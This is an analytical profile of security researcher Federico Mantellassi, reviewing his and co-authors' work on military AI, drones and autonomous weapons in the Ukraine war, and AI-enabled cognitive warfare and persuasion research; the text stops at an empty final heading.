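# Federico Mantellassi on AI, emerging technology and global security

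## Who Mantellassi is and how he describes military AI

Federico Mantellassi is a researcher who studies how new technologies affect war and international security. He works at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and writes mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), drones, online influence and neurotechnology (tools that record, alter or connect to brain and nervous system activity). He examines how armed forces and governments use these technologies and what rules states might agree on to limit them. He mainly writes policy papers for diplomats and officials, most of them with a co-author.

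### Career

Mantellassi earned a bachelor's degree in international studies at Leiden University and a master's degree in intelligence and international security at King's College London. In 2018 he joined the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), an international foundation that trains leaders, hosts dialogue and does policy research. The Swiss government supports the foundation, and 54 member states govern it. According to GCSP's profile, *Federico Mantellassi*, he helped to organise its executive courses and coordinated the Geneva Cyber 9/12 Strategy Challenge, an annual competition, before he became a research and project officer working on AI, neurotechnology and synthetic biology.

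He also coordinated GCSP's Polymath Initiative, an effort to build a community of scientists who can connect research and policymaking. The initiative's founder and director, Jean-Marc Rickli, headed GCSP's work on global and emerging risks and became Mantellassi's main co-author. Rickli has a doctorate in international relations from Oxford and taught defence studies at King's College London before he came to Geneva.

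Mantellassi moved to UNIDIR between April 2024, when GCSP still listed him among its staff, and December 2024, when UNIDIR published two of his reports. UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the United Nations that depends on voluntary funding. Its profile of him, also titled *Federico Mantellassi*, places him in its Security and Technology Programme. His work there includes the Science and Technology Watchtower, an EU-funded project that runs from 2025 to 2028. Networks of outside experts identify scientific developments relevant to nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons, and assess what they mean for disarmament. Mantellassi presented the project to diplomats in October 2025 and stressed the need to look for trends that cut across those fields, according to *UNIDIR launches ‘Science and Technology Watchtower’ project* (2025), from the UN Office for Disarmament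 Affairs (UNODA).

### What he wrote alone and what he wrote with others

Most of the work he wrote alone is short. The earliest piece is a November 2020 article on disinformation. In April 2022 he wrote three introductory pieces for GCSP's *In focus* series, on AI, neurotechnology and synthetic biology, and in February 2023 an essay on how digital technology can strengthen authoritarian governments. At UNIDIR he is the sole author of *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security* (2024), on artificially generated data that developers can use to train AI when real data are scarce or restricted. But that report summarises what participants said at a seminar, so it is weak evidence of his own opinions.

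Mantellassi wrote his more substantial papers on war with co-authors. In 2022 he and Rickli wrote about the security implications of metaverses (March) and AI in air forces (November), and they wrote a chapter with Valentin Julliard on what the war in Ukraine implied for future warfare (August). In 2023 he and Rickli published the chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* in the book *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation*, a paper on neurotechnology with Ricardo Chavarriaga, and a brief on cognitive warfare with Gwyn Glasser. They published *The War in Ukraine* in April 2024.

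Mantellassi's co-authors changed when he changed employers. He wrote *Cloud Computing and International Security* (2024) with Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads his programme at UNIDIR, and *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (2025) with Edward Madziwa. He was also one of five contributors to *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026), a conference report on neurotechnology.

It is hard to tell which ideas in the joint papers are Mantellassi's own, because the papers don't specify who contributed what, and his usual co-author at GCSP was a senior colleague who had already published a book on some of the same themes. It is fairest to credit a joint paper's views to all its authors. The views are not official positions either, since GCSP and UNIDIR both print a notice that they belong to the authors.

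### The argument over a military revolution

Rickli and Mantellassi open their 2023 chapter by calling AI "the defining technology of this generation", and point to a debate in strategic studies over whether it will bring the next military revolution. Their 2024 paper on Ukraine gives the history of that debate and their own view.

They use "emerging technology" to mean a relatively new technology that is growing fast, could be highly disruptive and has effects that are still uncertain. Many such technologies are also dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A hobbyist's quadcopter, for example, can film a wedding or direct artillery fire. Armies can therefore buy useful equipment on the open market, and any rule that restricts the equipment also affects its civilian users.

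Writers on strategy also distinguish the nature of war from its character. War's nature, a violent contest of wills between opponents, supposedly stays constant. Its character is how people fight in a given period, which changes with weapons, organisation and politics. The machine gun changed the character of war. Predicting that AI will change war's nature is a much bolder claim, for instance that machines will take over so much of the fighting and the decisions that human will no longer matters much.

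Since the 1990s, theorists have announced a series of "revolutions in military affairs", in which new technology, operating concepts and forms of organisation together transform how armies fight. Rickli and Mantellassi link the idea's appeal to the conflicts of the time, when large wars between states were rare and Western governments were occupied with terrorism and insurgency. Many analysts came to expect wars to be small, remote and precise, and one forecast was that direct human participation would become rare. Other scholars objected that technology mainly makes war more complex, that success goes to whoever manages the complexity best, and that the value of a new weapon therefore depends on how well an army can adapt to it.

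AI has revived the dispute, and Rickli and Mantellassi sort expert opinion into three camps:

- **Enthusiasts** expect AI to alter the character of war dramatically, from the movements of small units up to national strategy, and in time perhaps its nature. They stress that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can make a growing number of weapon functions autonomous.
- **Deniers** think the technical and organisational hurdles are too high. For them AI is too immature and unreliable for the realities of war.
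- **Pragmatists** expect some change in the character of war, but of a more limited and less revolutionary kind.

Better systems can overcome the technical immaturity that the deniers point to. The organisational hurdles they cite may last longer, since a more capable model will not fix an army's inability to share data between its units.

Rickli and Mantellassi come closest to the pragmatists. Their main demand is that predictions about AI rest on its actual use against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. They studied Ukraine for that reason, while accepting that one unfinished war allows only limited generalisation. They concluded that AI and cheap drones are starting to change the battlefield but cannot decide a war on their own.

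### Three roles for AI

The 2024 paper also divides the military uses of AI into three roles.

As an analytical enabler, AI collects, combines and analyses data faster and on a larger scale than human staff could. Ukrainian forces, for example, have used software from the company Primer that translates intercepted Russian communications and highlights the relevant parts in a searchable database. This mainly saves time. Military planners describe combat decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and a side that completes the loop faster can strike before its opponent adjusts. Such software speeds up the first two steps, and a person can still make the decision.

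As a disruptor, AI produces deceptive text, images and video and helps to spread them. Early in the war someone circulated a deepfake, a fabricated video made to look real, in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. It was crude, and the Ukrainian authorities and public quickly exposed it. Rickli and Mantellassi judged that such material had so far had little effect on the fighting, though they expected the fakes to improve.

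Disinformation can spread without deepfakes. In his 2022 GCSP article on AI, Mantellassi explained how social media recommendation algorithms contribute to its spread. Companies set these algorithms to keep users on the platform. Sensational and emotional posts, and posts that confirm what users already believe, do this better than balanced ones, so the algorithms promote them. This helps disinformation travel further, even if the companies didn't intend it, and states have learned to exploit the effect.

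As a force multiplier, AI makes weapons more autonomous. The Ukrainian Saker Scout drone can reportedly find, identify and attack 64 types of Russian military object. It has also reportedly attacked without human control when jamming cut its link to the operator. In that mode, it fits the usual description of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

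Rickli and Mantellassi use "force multiplier" more narrowly than soldiers, who generally apply it to anything that lets a force achieve more with the same numbers. The translation software would qualify under that broader meaning. A single machine can also fill more than one role, since a drone has to analyse images before it can choose a target. The scheme therefore works better as a list of jobs AI does in war than as a way of classifying particular systems.

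### Machines as surrogates and teammates

The force-multiplier role connects with an older idea of Rickli's. In the book *Surrogate Warfare*, he and Andreas Krieg examined how states pass some of the burden of fighting to surrogates such as militias, companies, volunteer hackers and, increasingly, machines. A state that wants to be able to deny what its surrogate does cannot direct it closely, so the surrogate may escalate a conflict further than the state wished.

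Mantellassi applied the idea to weapons in his 2022 article, writing that growing autonomy creates "true technological surrogates on the battlefield". The comparison is useful but limited, because a militia may escape control by pursuing its own aims, while the difficulty he describes with a weapon is that its users may not foresee what it will do.

Mantellassi groups the worries about lethal autonomous weapons under predictability, explainability and responsibility. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data instead of following explicit instructions, and if it keeps learning in use it may act in ways that nobody programmed. Its workings are also opaque, so investigators may be unable to establish why it attacked a particular target. It is unclear who would be legally responsible for an attack that no one intended or could explain. A system trained on biased, unrepresentative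 data could also mistake civilians for combatants. He reports that many people doubt such weapons can comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and that many countries and organisations want a ban. He does not endorse a ban in the article, but calls more generally for strong legal and normative frameworks around AI.

Rickli and Mantellassi look at the same relationship from the operator's side in *Human-Machine Teaming in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Air Power*, which they wrote in November 2022 and GCSP reposted in January 2023. Their example is the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed one and cooperates with its pilot. They argue that machines are turning from tools into teammates, and that the quality of the interaction between pilot and machine matters as much as the machine's technical sophistication. Their central problem is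 trust, because a pilot has to rely on an autonomous partner more than on a simple instrument, yet machine learning makes that partner harder to trust. They add that neurotechnology may bring further complications once it converges with AI.

These are problems of control over systems with limited, specific abilities. On more advanced AI, Mantellassi wrote in April 2022 that "we remain far from AGI", artificial general intelligence, which he described as AI that can outperform humans in most cognitive tasks. He added that even without AGI, the technology would pose profound challenges to security and society. His remark that AGI was far off came before the release of ChatGPT that November and has aged badly. His second point does not depend on how close AGI is, since biased targeting or automated propaganda can do harm without it. The article does not discuss an advanced AI system escaping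 human control.

### Consequences between states

In his 2022 article, Mantellassi also reports that some analysts fear autonomous weapons will favour offensive postures, encourage first strikes and make arms races more likely. The reasoning is familiar from earlier weapons. If a fast attack could disable an opponent before it responds, each side has a motive to move first in a crisis and knows that the other does too.

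He sees a related danger in the competition between the United States and China. Both countries export AI technology, and with it their preferred ways of governing digital life. Governments and companies that fear "falling behind" may treat privacy and ethical safeguards as delays and drop them.

In their 2024 paper, Rickli and Mantellassi apply this worry to military planning. They observe that major militaries widely expect AI to give its adopters faster operations, greater mass and better decisions, but that these expectations remain unproven. An army that believes them anyway has a reason to field AI early and play down the risks. This could do damage even if AI falls short of the expectations, because commanders would depend on systems that had never been used against a capable enemy.

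As a remedy, Mantellassi's 2022 series promotes "ethics and security by design", under which developers consider misuse from the start instead of after release. The principle is sensible, but it requires patience from the same governments and companies that he describes as afraid to slow down.

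## The war in Ukraine as a test of drones and AI

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began one of the first major wars between states since AI and cheap commercial drones became widely available. In their April 2024 paper on the war, Rickli and Mantellassi argue that new technology cannot yet decide a war on its own, because ammunition, tanks, guns, trained soldiers and the ability to organise them still matter most.

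They worked from published sources, mainly news reports, think-tank studies and official statements, cited in more than 200 notes. This let them cover a lot, but it also put figures from different years side by side. For example, their estimate of drone losses dates from 2022 and their figure for artillery casualties from August 2023.

They divide the war up to March 2024 into six phases:

- **February to April 2022:** Russia sent 200,000 troops into Ukraine along four axes, expected to win in ten days, and failed.
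- **April to summer 2022:** Russia concentrated on the east and relied on heavy artillery.
- **September to November 2022:** Ukraine surprised the Russians near Kharkiv and recovered large areas, including the city of Kherson.
- **December 2022 to June 2023:** The front barely moved while the two armies fought over Bakhmut.
- **June to December 2023:** A second Ukrainian counter-offensive failed against prepared defences.
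- **From December 2023:** The front settled into stalemate and Russia regained the initiative.

The phases matter to the argument because the same weapon could do well in one and badly in the next.

Much of the argument was in place by August 2022, when Rickli, Mantellassi and Valentin Julliard wrote a chapter for *The Russia-Ukraine War's Implications for Global Security*, by Ahmadi, Allard and colleagues (2022). They wrote that drones had "not yet become a panacea", that armies were adopting new technology slowly, and that Russian jamming had reduced the advantage of drones once the fighting moved east. They also expected more autonomous weapons and a "return of mass", in which armies would field many cheap systems instead of a few expensive ones. The 2024 paper has far more evidence but reaches nearly the same conclusion. That conclusion may have been right both times, but having already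 published it may also have influenced how the authors read the later evidence.

### Drones in the first two years

Up to early 2024, drones were most important for observation. Rickli and Mantellassi cite an estimate that Ukrainian forces identified 86% of their targets through drone reconnaissance. Drone operators also watched where shells landed and helped gunners correct their aim. With drones constantly overhead, neither army could easily gather troops for an attack without the other noticing, which helped freeze the front.

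Ukraine also used drones to make up for a shortage of shells, since Russia could often fire five times as many. At first, soldiers dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters. Later they used first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching live video from the drone's camera. Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers before the war and up to 200 by early 2024, when it planned to build a million FPV drones within the year. Russia started slowly, partly because its soldiers needed senior approval for strikes, but it copied what worked. In September 2023 it carried out about 200 FPV strikes, compared with Ukraine's 400. By early 2024 each side was carrying out about 1,000 a month.

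Both armies lost a lot of equipment as a result. According to the paper's estimates, Ukraine lost around 90% of the drones it used, a typical drone survived three to six flights, and monthly losses reached 10,000. The 90% estimate comes from the first months of the war, when most drones were supposed to return. Such a figure would mean little for FPV drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target.

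Drones achieved more at sea. Ukraine had no working navy, so it built explosive boats from commercial parts, apparently including a jet-ski engine and a Starlink satellite antenna. It reportedly destroyed 40% of Russia's naval tonnage in the Black Sea with these boats and with missiles, and it forced Russia to move part of its fleet. This is the paper's best evidence against its cautious thesis, although missiles did some of the damage.

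### Permissive environments and pilot skill

Rickli and Mantellassi attribute many of the early successes to what they call a permissive environment, battlefield conditions that let a technology work at its best. Their main example is the TB2, a large Turkish military drone that can stay in the air for many hours. In the first weeks of the war, TB2s destroyed Russian armoured vehicles and air defences and slowed the Russian advance on the Zhytomyr front, west of Kyiv. The Russians were easy targets because their armour drove in long columns on main roads without infantry or air support, their air defence and jamming were poor, and they had overstretched their supply lines.

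By the summer of 2022 the front had become more static. Russia had shorter supply lines, better-organised air defences and more effective jamming, and its troops learned to shoot down the slow, low-flying TB2. Losing the drones was expensive, at $2 million to $10 million each. The TB2 had changed little, so its poorer results must have been due mostly to the conditions around it.

The argument works less well for small drones, because a permissive environment matters most for weapons that are too expensive to lose. Ukraine could afford to lose small drones in large numbers, so they remained useful after Russian defences improved.

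The success rate of an FPV flight also depended on the pilot's skill, varying from 10% to 80%, according to a February 2024 report in *The Economist* that the paper cites. At those rates, a brigade with the weakest pilots would need about 800 drones to score as many hits as a brigade with the best pilots would from 100 identical ones, so the number of drones alone is a poor measure of what a force can do. Rickli and Mantellassi use the range to support their wider point that the quality of soldiers still matters in a war full of new technology. The range also gives armies a reason to want software that can take over some of the pilot's work.

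### How much of it was AI

The paper's discussion of AI includes GIS Arta, a Ukrainian application that people often compare to Uber. It takes in data from drones, smartphones, rangefinders and artillery computers, and sends each target to the closest suitable weapon. It reportedly cut the time between a call for fire and the shot almost tenfold, so a 20-minute mission would take about two minutes. Faster and more accurate fire let Ukraine do more with fewer guns and move them more often. DELTA, another Ukrainian system, gathers reports from sources such as drone footage and human informants and displays them on a shared map.

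Rickli and Mantellassi count both systems as AI, but the tasks they describe don't require AI in the strict sense. Ordinary software can match a target to the nearest available gun, much as it matches a taxi to a passenger. A shared map doesn't need machine learning either, and soldiers entered much of the data by hand. Some parts of these systems may use machine learning, but the paper gives no evidence that this produced the gain in speed.

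Other examples are more clearly AI, such as Primer's translation software, the Saker Scout's target recognition, and the facial recognition from Clearview AI that helped Ukraine identify dead Russian soldiers. The paper includes reports that these were used but no measurement of their effect on the fighting. The head of the software company Palantir claimed that the company was responsible for "most of the targeting" in Ukraine, which the authors note is hard to verify. The tenfold improvement is therefore better evidence for the value of connecting soldiers and guns through software than for the value of AI.

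The paper also describes the limits of all these systems. Ukrainian units still suffered communication breakdowns, chaotic withdrawals and friendly fire, and commanders and their soldiers often had different pictures of the battle. Russia had advertised its plans to use AI on the battlefield, but the authors found little sign of AI in Russian decision-making. They suggest that sanctions, the emigration of skilled workers and a weak domestic AI industry may explain this.

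### Why cyberattacks had little effect

Many experts had expected Russia to accompany its invasion with devastating cyberattacks on essential services and military networks. Researchers had counted 636 cyberattacks against Ukraine and 331 against Russia by December 2023, but most overloaded websites with traffic or stole data to leak it. Rickli and Mantellassi conclude that Russia's attacks caused some confusion but did little to advance its military aims.

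One explanation is that a serious cyberattack takes a long time to prepare. Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian power grid in 2015 and 2016 took 19 months and two and a half years to plan, respectively. Russia's army expected to win within days, so it had little reason to prepare for so long, and it couldn't make up the time once its plan had failed. Attackers also have to tailor a cyberattack to a particular target, which makes it much harder to redirect than a shell, and commanders find it hard to measure the damage afterwards.

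Ukraine was also well prepared. It had years of experience with Russian hacking, close support from the United States, and help from companies such as Microsoft. Russia may also have held back for fear that an attack would spread to NATO countries. Its NotPetya attack in 2017 had spread far beyond Ukraine and caused more than $10 billion in damage. The authors cannot tell how much each cause contributed because Russia's planning remains secret.

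Rickli and Mantellassi found the IT Army of Ukraine a more interesting development. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, called on volunteers to attack Russian targets online, and a Telegram channel that listed targets grew to as many as 300,000 users, though probably far fewer people took part. The volunteers attacked targets including the website of the gas company Gazprom and Russian rail and flight booking services.

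The authors treat the IT Army as a case of surrogate warfare, which brings a loss of control. It is also unclear whether Russia may lawfully target a volunteer in another country who disrupts Russian military communications. The International Committee of the Red Cross responded to the growth of such groups with eight rules for civilian hackers and four obligations for states.

### Artillery, armour and soldiers

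Artillery had caused more than 70% of all casualties by the paper's count. Russia fired up to 60,000 shells a day and Ukraine up to about 7,000. Ukraine's partners struggled to close the gap. In spring 2023 the European Union promised about a million shells within a year but had delivered only 300,000 by December. Rickli and Mantellassi largely blame the shortage of ammunition for Ukraine's loss of the city of Avdiivka in early 2024.

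The artillery figure counts casualties only by the weapon that fired. If drones identified 86% of Ukraine's targets, many of the casualties from Ukrainian shells also depended on a drone. Rickli and Mantellassi similarly write that drones were enhancing artillery, not replacing it.

Their other main evidence is Ukraine's failed counter-offensive of 2023. Ukraine had spent months gathering Western tanks and armoured vehicles, and in the first two weeks it lost up to 20% of the equipment it committed. Russia had prepared a 130-kilometre line of trenches, minefields and tank obstacles. Most of the attacking Ukrainian troops had never seen combat and had only five weeks of training. The authors conclude that Ukraine needed more armour, mine-clearing equipment, soldiers and training time, and that more AI would not have made up for the lack of them.

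They also deny that the losses made the tank obsolete. Neither side controlled the air, so tanks had to attack without the air support that normally protects them. They argue that an army should not dismiss a weapon because it did badly in unfavourable conditions.

The authors were also sceptical of expensive new weapons. Russia used hypersonic missiles in combat for the first time, but they judged the missiles more symbolic than useful. A later study of the same war, *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog*, similarly found that Russian threats and propaganda had created myths about weapons whose military use was unclear.

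### Autonomous weapons and the UN talks

Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to make drones more autonomous. A drone that needs a pilot is useless once it loses its radio link, but onboard software can let it continue the attack. Automation also speeds up targeting. Besides the Saker Scout, Rickli and Mantellassi cite a new version of Russia's Lancet drone that can reportedly find targets by itself and fly in swarms. They call this an arms race, but add that outsiders struggle to tell how autonomous any particular weapon is.

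In some drones, a pilot chooses the target and the software only steers the final approach. This helps against jamming, but a person still decides whether to attack. A drone that chooses its own target is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. Reports from the front are not always clear about which kind they describe.

The authors' boldest political conclusion from these reports is that in intense wars, "the immediate pressures of the battlefield are stronger than the normative and ethical pressures" that hold autonomous weapons back. They expect other states to follow quickly if Russia and Ukraine get good results and no international rules stop them. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* also warns that armies racing to out-innovate an enemy may neglect ethics and rigorous testing.

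The conclusion is plausible, but the war tested only a weak form of restraint, because no treaty specifically banned autonomous weapons. Both sides have kept some other limits under heavy pressure, most obviously the one on using nuclear weapons. The evidence shows that moral unease without a binding rule did little to slow development, but what a treaty could have done is still unknown.

States have discussed such rules for years in a UN group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Some governments in the group argue that autonomy could make weapons more accurate and so help protect civilians. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a text. It was due to report to the convention's review conference in late 2026.

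If Rickli and Mantellassi are right about battlefield pressure, delay makes an agreement harder, because a ban would require more states to give up weapons they already rely on. Limits on use would require them to give up less. For example, the limits could let software steer a drone to a target that a person has chosen, but forbid it to search for people to attack. They would still be hard to verify, since a software update could remove them.

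### What later evidence changed

The paper's account of what kills soldiers was out of date within about two years. In September 2026 Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded, and attributed 32,739 of these, about 70%, to drones, as Rushton (2026) reported in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*. Artillery had caused roughly the same share of casualties in 2023.

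The comparison is imprecise, since the older figure covered the whole war and the newer one covers a single month of Russian losses. Ukraine also has an interest in reporting high numbers, and its units earn points for verified strikes, which they exchange for drones and other equipment. The defence ministry says that the Delta system holds video of every strike and that Brave1, a government innovation body, checks the footage. This makes strikes hard to invent, though a video may not show how badly a soldier was hurt. Even allowing for large errors, drones have moved from assisting the artillery to causing a large part of the casualties themselves.

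Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, went further and said that drones carried out over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Many of those strikes may have wounded nobody, and Fedorov has long promoted drones.

Rickli and Mantellassi also ranked tanks and armoured vehicles as the most important assets after artillery, a judgement that has held up poorly, at least for this war. A Ukrainian military spokesman said that by September 2026 the zone in which drones could readily kill reached 20 kilometres and Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Rushton adds that drones have taken over many of the tank's roles on both sides. Rickli and Mantellassi can still reply that tanks might do better with control of the air, but the war has not tested this.

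Other judgements held up well. The authors expected more cheap drones and expected each side to copy the other's advantages. Most importantly, drones had not ended the war by late October 2026, even though Ukraine credited them with 302,000 Russian casualties since January.

Their forecast that jamming would make drones more autonomous is harder to check. The casualty figures do not separate drones that a pilot flew into the target from drones that software guided. Armies have also avoided jamming without AI, by controlling drones through a trailing fibre-optic cable instead of a radio link. The spread of drones is therefore poor evidence that AI weapons are spreading.

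### Have drones transformed war?

Rickli and Mantellassi's case is much stronger than it was in 2024. Drones now cause most of the casualties, keep tanks away from the front and make movement dangerous far behind it. Russian military bloggers estimate that soldiers who reach certain parts of the front survive for 20 to 35 minutes on average, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*. This is a rough guess about the worst places, but it fits the wider picture. In 2024 they could still quote the objection that drones cannot seize and hold ground. By February 2026 machines were increasingly holding Ukraine's front line, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *'We don't have infantry'*.

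Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that other armies should copy Ukraine. Fedirko (*Is Ukraine the future of war?*, 2026) argues that states turn to drones largely because they cannot or will not mobilise the people and industry their ambitions require. On this view, Ukraine uses machines on the front line because it is short of infantry, and would like more of both. A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) argues that victory also depends on low-tech solutions and on combining them with advanced technology quickly and cheaply.

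Fedirko's argument explains why Ukraine adopted drones so fast, but the reason for adopting them does not make them less effective. A Russian assault force has to cross the same 20 kilometres whether Ukraine chose drones freely or out of need. Ukraine's shortage of infantry matters more when applying the lessons of the war to other countries, since an army with plenty of soldiers, shells and aircraft might use drones differently and face enemy drones under better conditions.

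Rickli and Mantellassi's central claim holds up partly because it is modest. Hardly any weapon decides a war alone, and artillery did not do so even when it caused 70% of the casualties. Their claim that the character of war was changing at "a relatively slow pace" was riskier, and the fighting since then counts against it. They qualified this claim in the same paper, writing that a "drone revolution is indeed under way", driven by small, cheap and numerous machines. That statement has held up better than their warning against seeing drones as game changers.

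## Cognitive warfare and the proposal to control subversion

Mantellassi began writing about online influence before the war in Ukraine. In GCSP's *#OnlyTogether can we stop the spread of disinformation; democracy depends on it* (2020), he argued that disinformation has become so destructive because the people who create it can now reach huge audiences and target particular people accurately. In *Our Digital Future*, Rickli and Mantellassi (2022) extended this concern to metaverses, shared virtual worlds that people would enter through devices such as headsets. They expected manipulation to work better there, partly because the devices could record eye movements and bodily reactions. In GCSP's *Digital Authoritarianism* (2023), Mantellassi argued that digital technology has mostly strengthened authoritarian governments and weakened democracies, although many people had expected it to spread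 democracy.

Rickli, Mantellassi and Glasser (2023) brought these concerns together in *Peace of Mind*, a policy brief on conflict between states. They argued that AI and neurotechnology will make it much easier to manipulate an adversary's population, and that states need international rules to limit this. How urgent such rules are depends largely on whether the manipulation works.

### What cognitive warfare means

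The brief starts from subversion, which means covertly exploiting weaknesses in an adversary's institutions or society to turn them against it. A traditional example is a spy who rises to a senior post in a foreign ministry and steers its policy. Cognitive warfare is subversion that pursues strategic goals by targeting how people understand and decide. Rickli and colleagues call the mind the sixth domain of warfare, after land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

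They distinguish information warfare, which tries to control the flow of information, from cognitive warfare, which tries to control how people respond to it. A government that blocks a foreign news site is controlling the flow. If it works out which stories make a rival's supporters give up on voting and then feeds them those stories, it is trying to control the response.

The distinction is hard to apply, because almost all propaganda tries to influence how people respond. The brief also quotes researchers who reserve the term "cognitive warfare" for "brain control" with weaponised neuroscience, but its main example is Russia's use of fake social media accounts around the 2016 US election, which needed no neuroscience. The term therefore covers both ordinary online propaganda and direct interference with the brain. The brief gives no real case of direct interference, so any test of whether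 cognitive warfare works has to rely on cases of propaganda.

### Four limits that AI may loosen

According to Rickli and colleagues, subversion used to require the means of a powerful state to be effective, and even then its impact was usually limited. They give four reasons for this, drawing on Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studies subversion and cyber operations. They expect new technology, above all AI, to weaken all four.

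| Limit | Why it held subversion back | How the authors expect AI to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Preparing agents and getting them into an institution takes a lot of time and money | Software produces the material, so a campaign costs much less |
| Coordination | A slow campaign needs many different activities to add up to one result | AI directs networks of fake accounts automatically |
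| Scope | Shifting national opinion means reaching a large part of the public | Generated content spreads to huge audiences online |
| Granularity | Manipulation has to fit the thinking of particular people and groups | Algorithms profile people from their data, and chatbots adjust to each person during a conversation |

If they are right, small groups and even individuals could run campaigns that once required an intelligence service. States might also achieve more through automated manipulation than through force.

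Maschmeyer himself is more sceptical. In a 2021 article in *International Security*, he argued that subversive operations face a trilemma between speed, intensity and control, in which improving one usually weakens the others. AI doesn't obviously remove this trade-off. It can write thousands of posts in an hour, but operators who publish them unread no longer control their campaign's message.

### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

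The brief cites the 2016 US election as one of the most prominent examples of the impact of cognitive operations. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts, drew over 263.5 million engagements on Facebook and Instagram. The brief also reports at least 50,000 automated accounts on Twitter before the election.

An engagement is an action such as a like, share or comment, so one user could account for hundreds of them. The figure shows that the posts reached many people, but not that they changed any votes. Rickli and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the effects of such operations are "difficult to quantify" and that disinformation and cyberattacks have had a mixed record of achieving strategic goals.

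A study that Gregory Eady and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in January 2023, seven months before the brief, measured effects more directly. They linked about 1,500 Americans' survey answers to the posts in their Twitter feeds. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and most of the exposure was among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

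The study covered only Twitter, and a sample of that size could miss a small effect that might still matter in a close election. It also couldn't measure indirect damage, such as the loss of trust after Americans learned of the interference. Still, it is better evidence about votes than a count of engagements, and the brief does not mention the study.

### Deepfakes and messaging in the Ukraine war

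The war in Ukraine is a further test, because both governments had strong reasons to use every means of influence they had. In their 2024 paper, Rickli and Mantellassi discuss two deepfakes from the war. The first, a crude video of Zelensky, circulated in March 2022, about three weeks after the invasion began, though they date it to March 2023. In June 2023, hackers broke into some Russian television and radio channels and broadcast a much more realistic fake of Putin declaring martial law and calling for mass mobilisation. Rickli and Mantellassi describe this as Ukrainian retaliation, although more than a year separated the two videos. They identify no military result from either.

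The most effective campaign Rickli and Mantellassi describe was Ukraine's open persuasion of the West, which relied little on covert manipulation. Zelensky presented the war as a fight between democracy and autocracy, and StandForUkraine, a state-sponsored group of about 1,300 engineers, marketers and designers, spread Ukraine's message through Western media. Rickli and Mantellassi think this contributed to Western decisions to send weapons and impose sanctions, but they note that support later weakened as Western publics grew tired of the war.

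Russia had less success in the West, despite efforts such as Portal Kombat, a network of at least 193 websites that a French government agency exposed. But Rickli and Mantellassi argue that Russian messages were very effective in countries such as China, India, Pakistan, Iran and South Africa, where Russia blamed the West for shortages and rising prices. They therefore warn against concluding that Ukraine won the information war everywhere.

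Rickli and Mantellassi's evidence is that about half of the world's governments sided with Russia in UN votes or declined to condemn it. That fits the April 2022 vote to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council, which 93 countries supported, but not the vote a month earlier to condemn the invasion, which 141 supported. Governments also had other reasons for their votes, including trade and arms purchases. They also write that existing antipathy towards the West made people receptive, so Russia may have reinforced opinions more than it changed them.

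### What AI persuasion can do in experiments

Recent experiments with chatbots give the brief stronger support. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults, using 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model that tried to persuade them. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about nine points. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

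The study also found that extra training made an open model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as a leading commercial model from 2024. This supports the brief's claim that AI puts influence within reach of groups with little money.

The evidence supports the claim about granularity much less. Giving the models information about a participant, such as age, party and initial opinion, added only 0.43 points on average. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked much better, although the most persuasive versions also made more false claims. Personalisation might have a larger effect with the detailed behavioural data that Rickli and colleagues have in mind.

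Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people in four experiments. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed and coached the debaters, the two tied. AI's lead therefore seems to come more from how much information it can supply than from any special insight into the person it is talking to.

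Someone who changes their opinion may still not act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this with real petitions in two experiments on 14,779 people. Talking to AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and AI mostly affected the behaviour of people who already sympathised with the cause.

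That result matters for subversion because a campaign can do damage without changing anyone's views. Some of the Russian accounts in 2016 encouraged Black and Hispanic voters to boycott the election, while others tried to energise far-right voters. An AI that is good at getting people to act on views they already hold could help with both.

However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers paid people to have these conversations. Both the petition study and the 2025 study suggest that the main obstacle outside an experiment is getting people to engage at all. AI can produce far more material, but people have no more time to read it. A covert campaign also has to compete with political parties and activists who can use the same tools.

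### How covert campaigns have used AI

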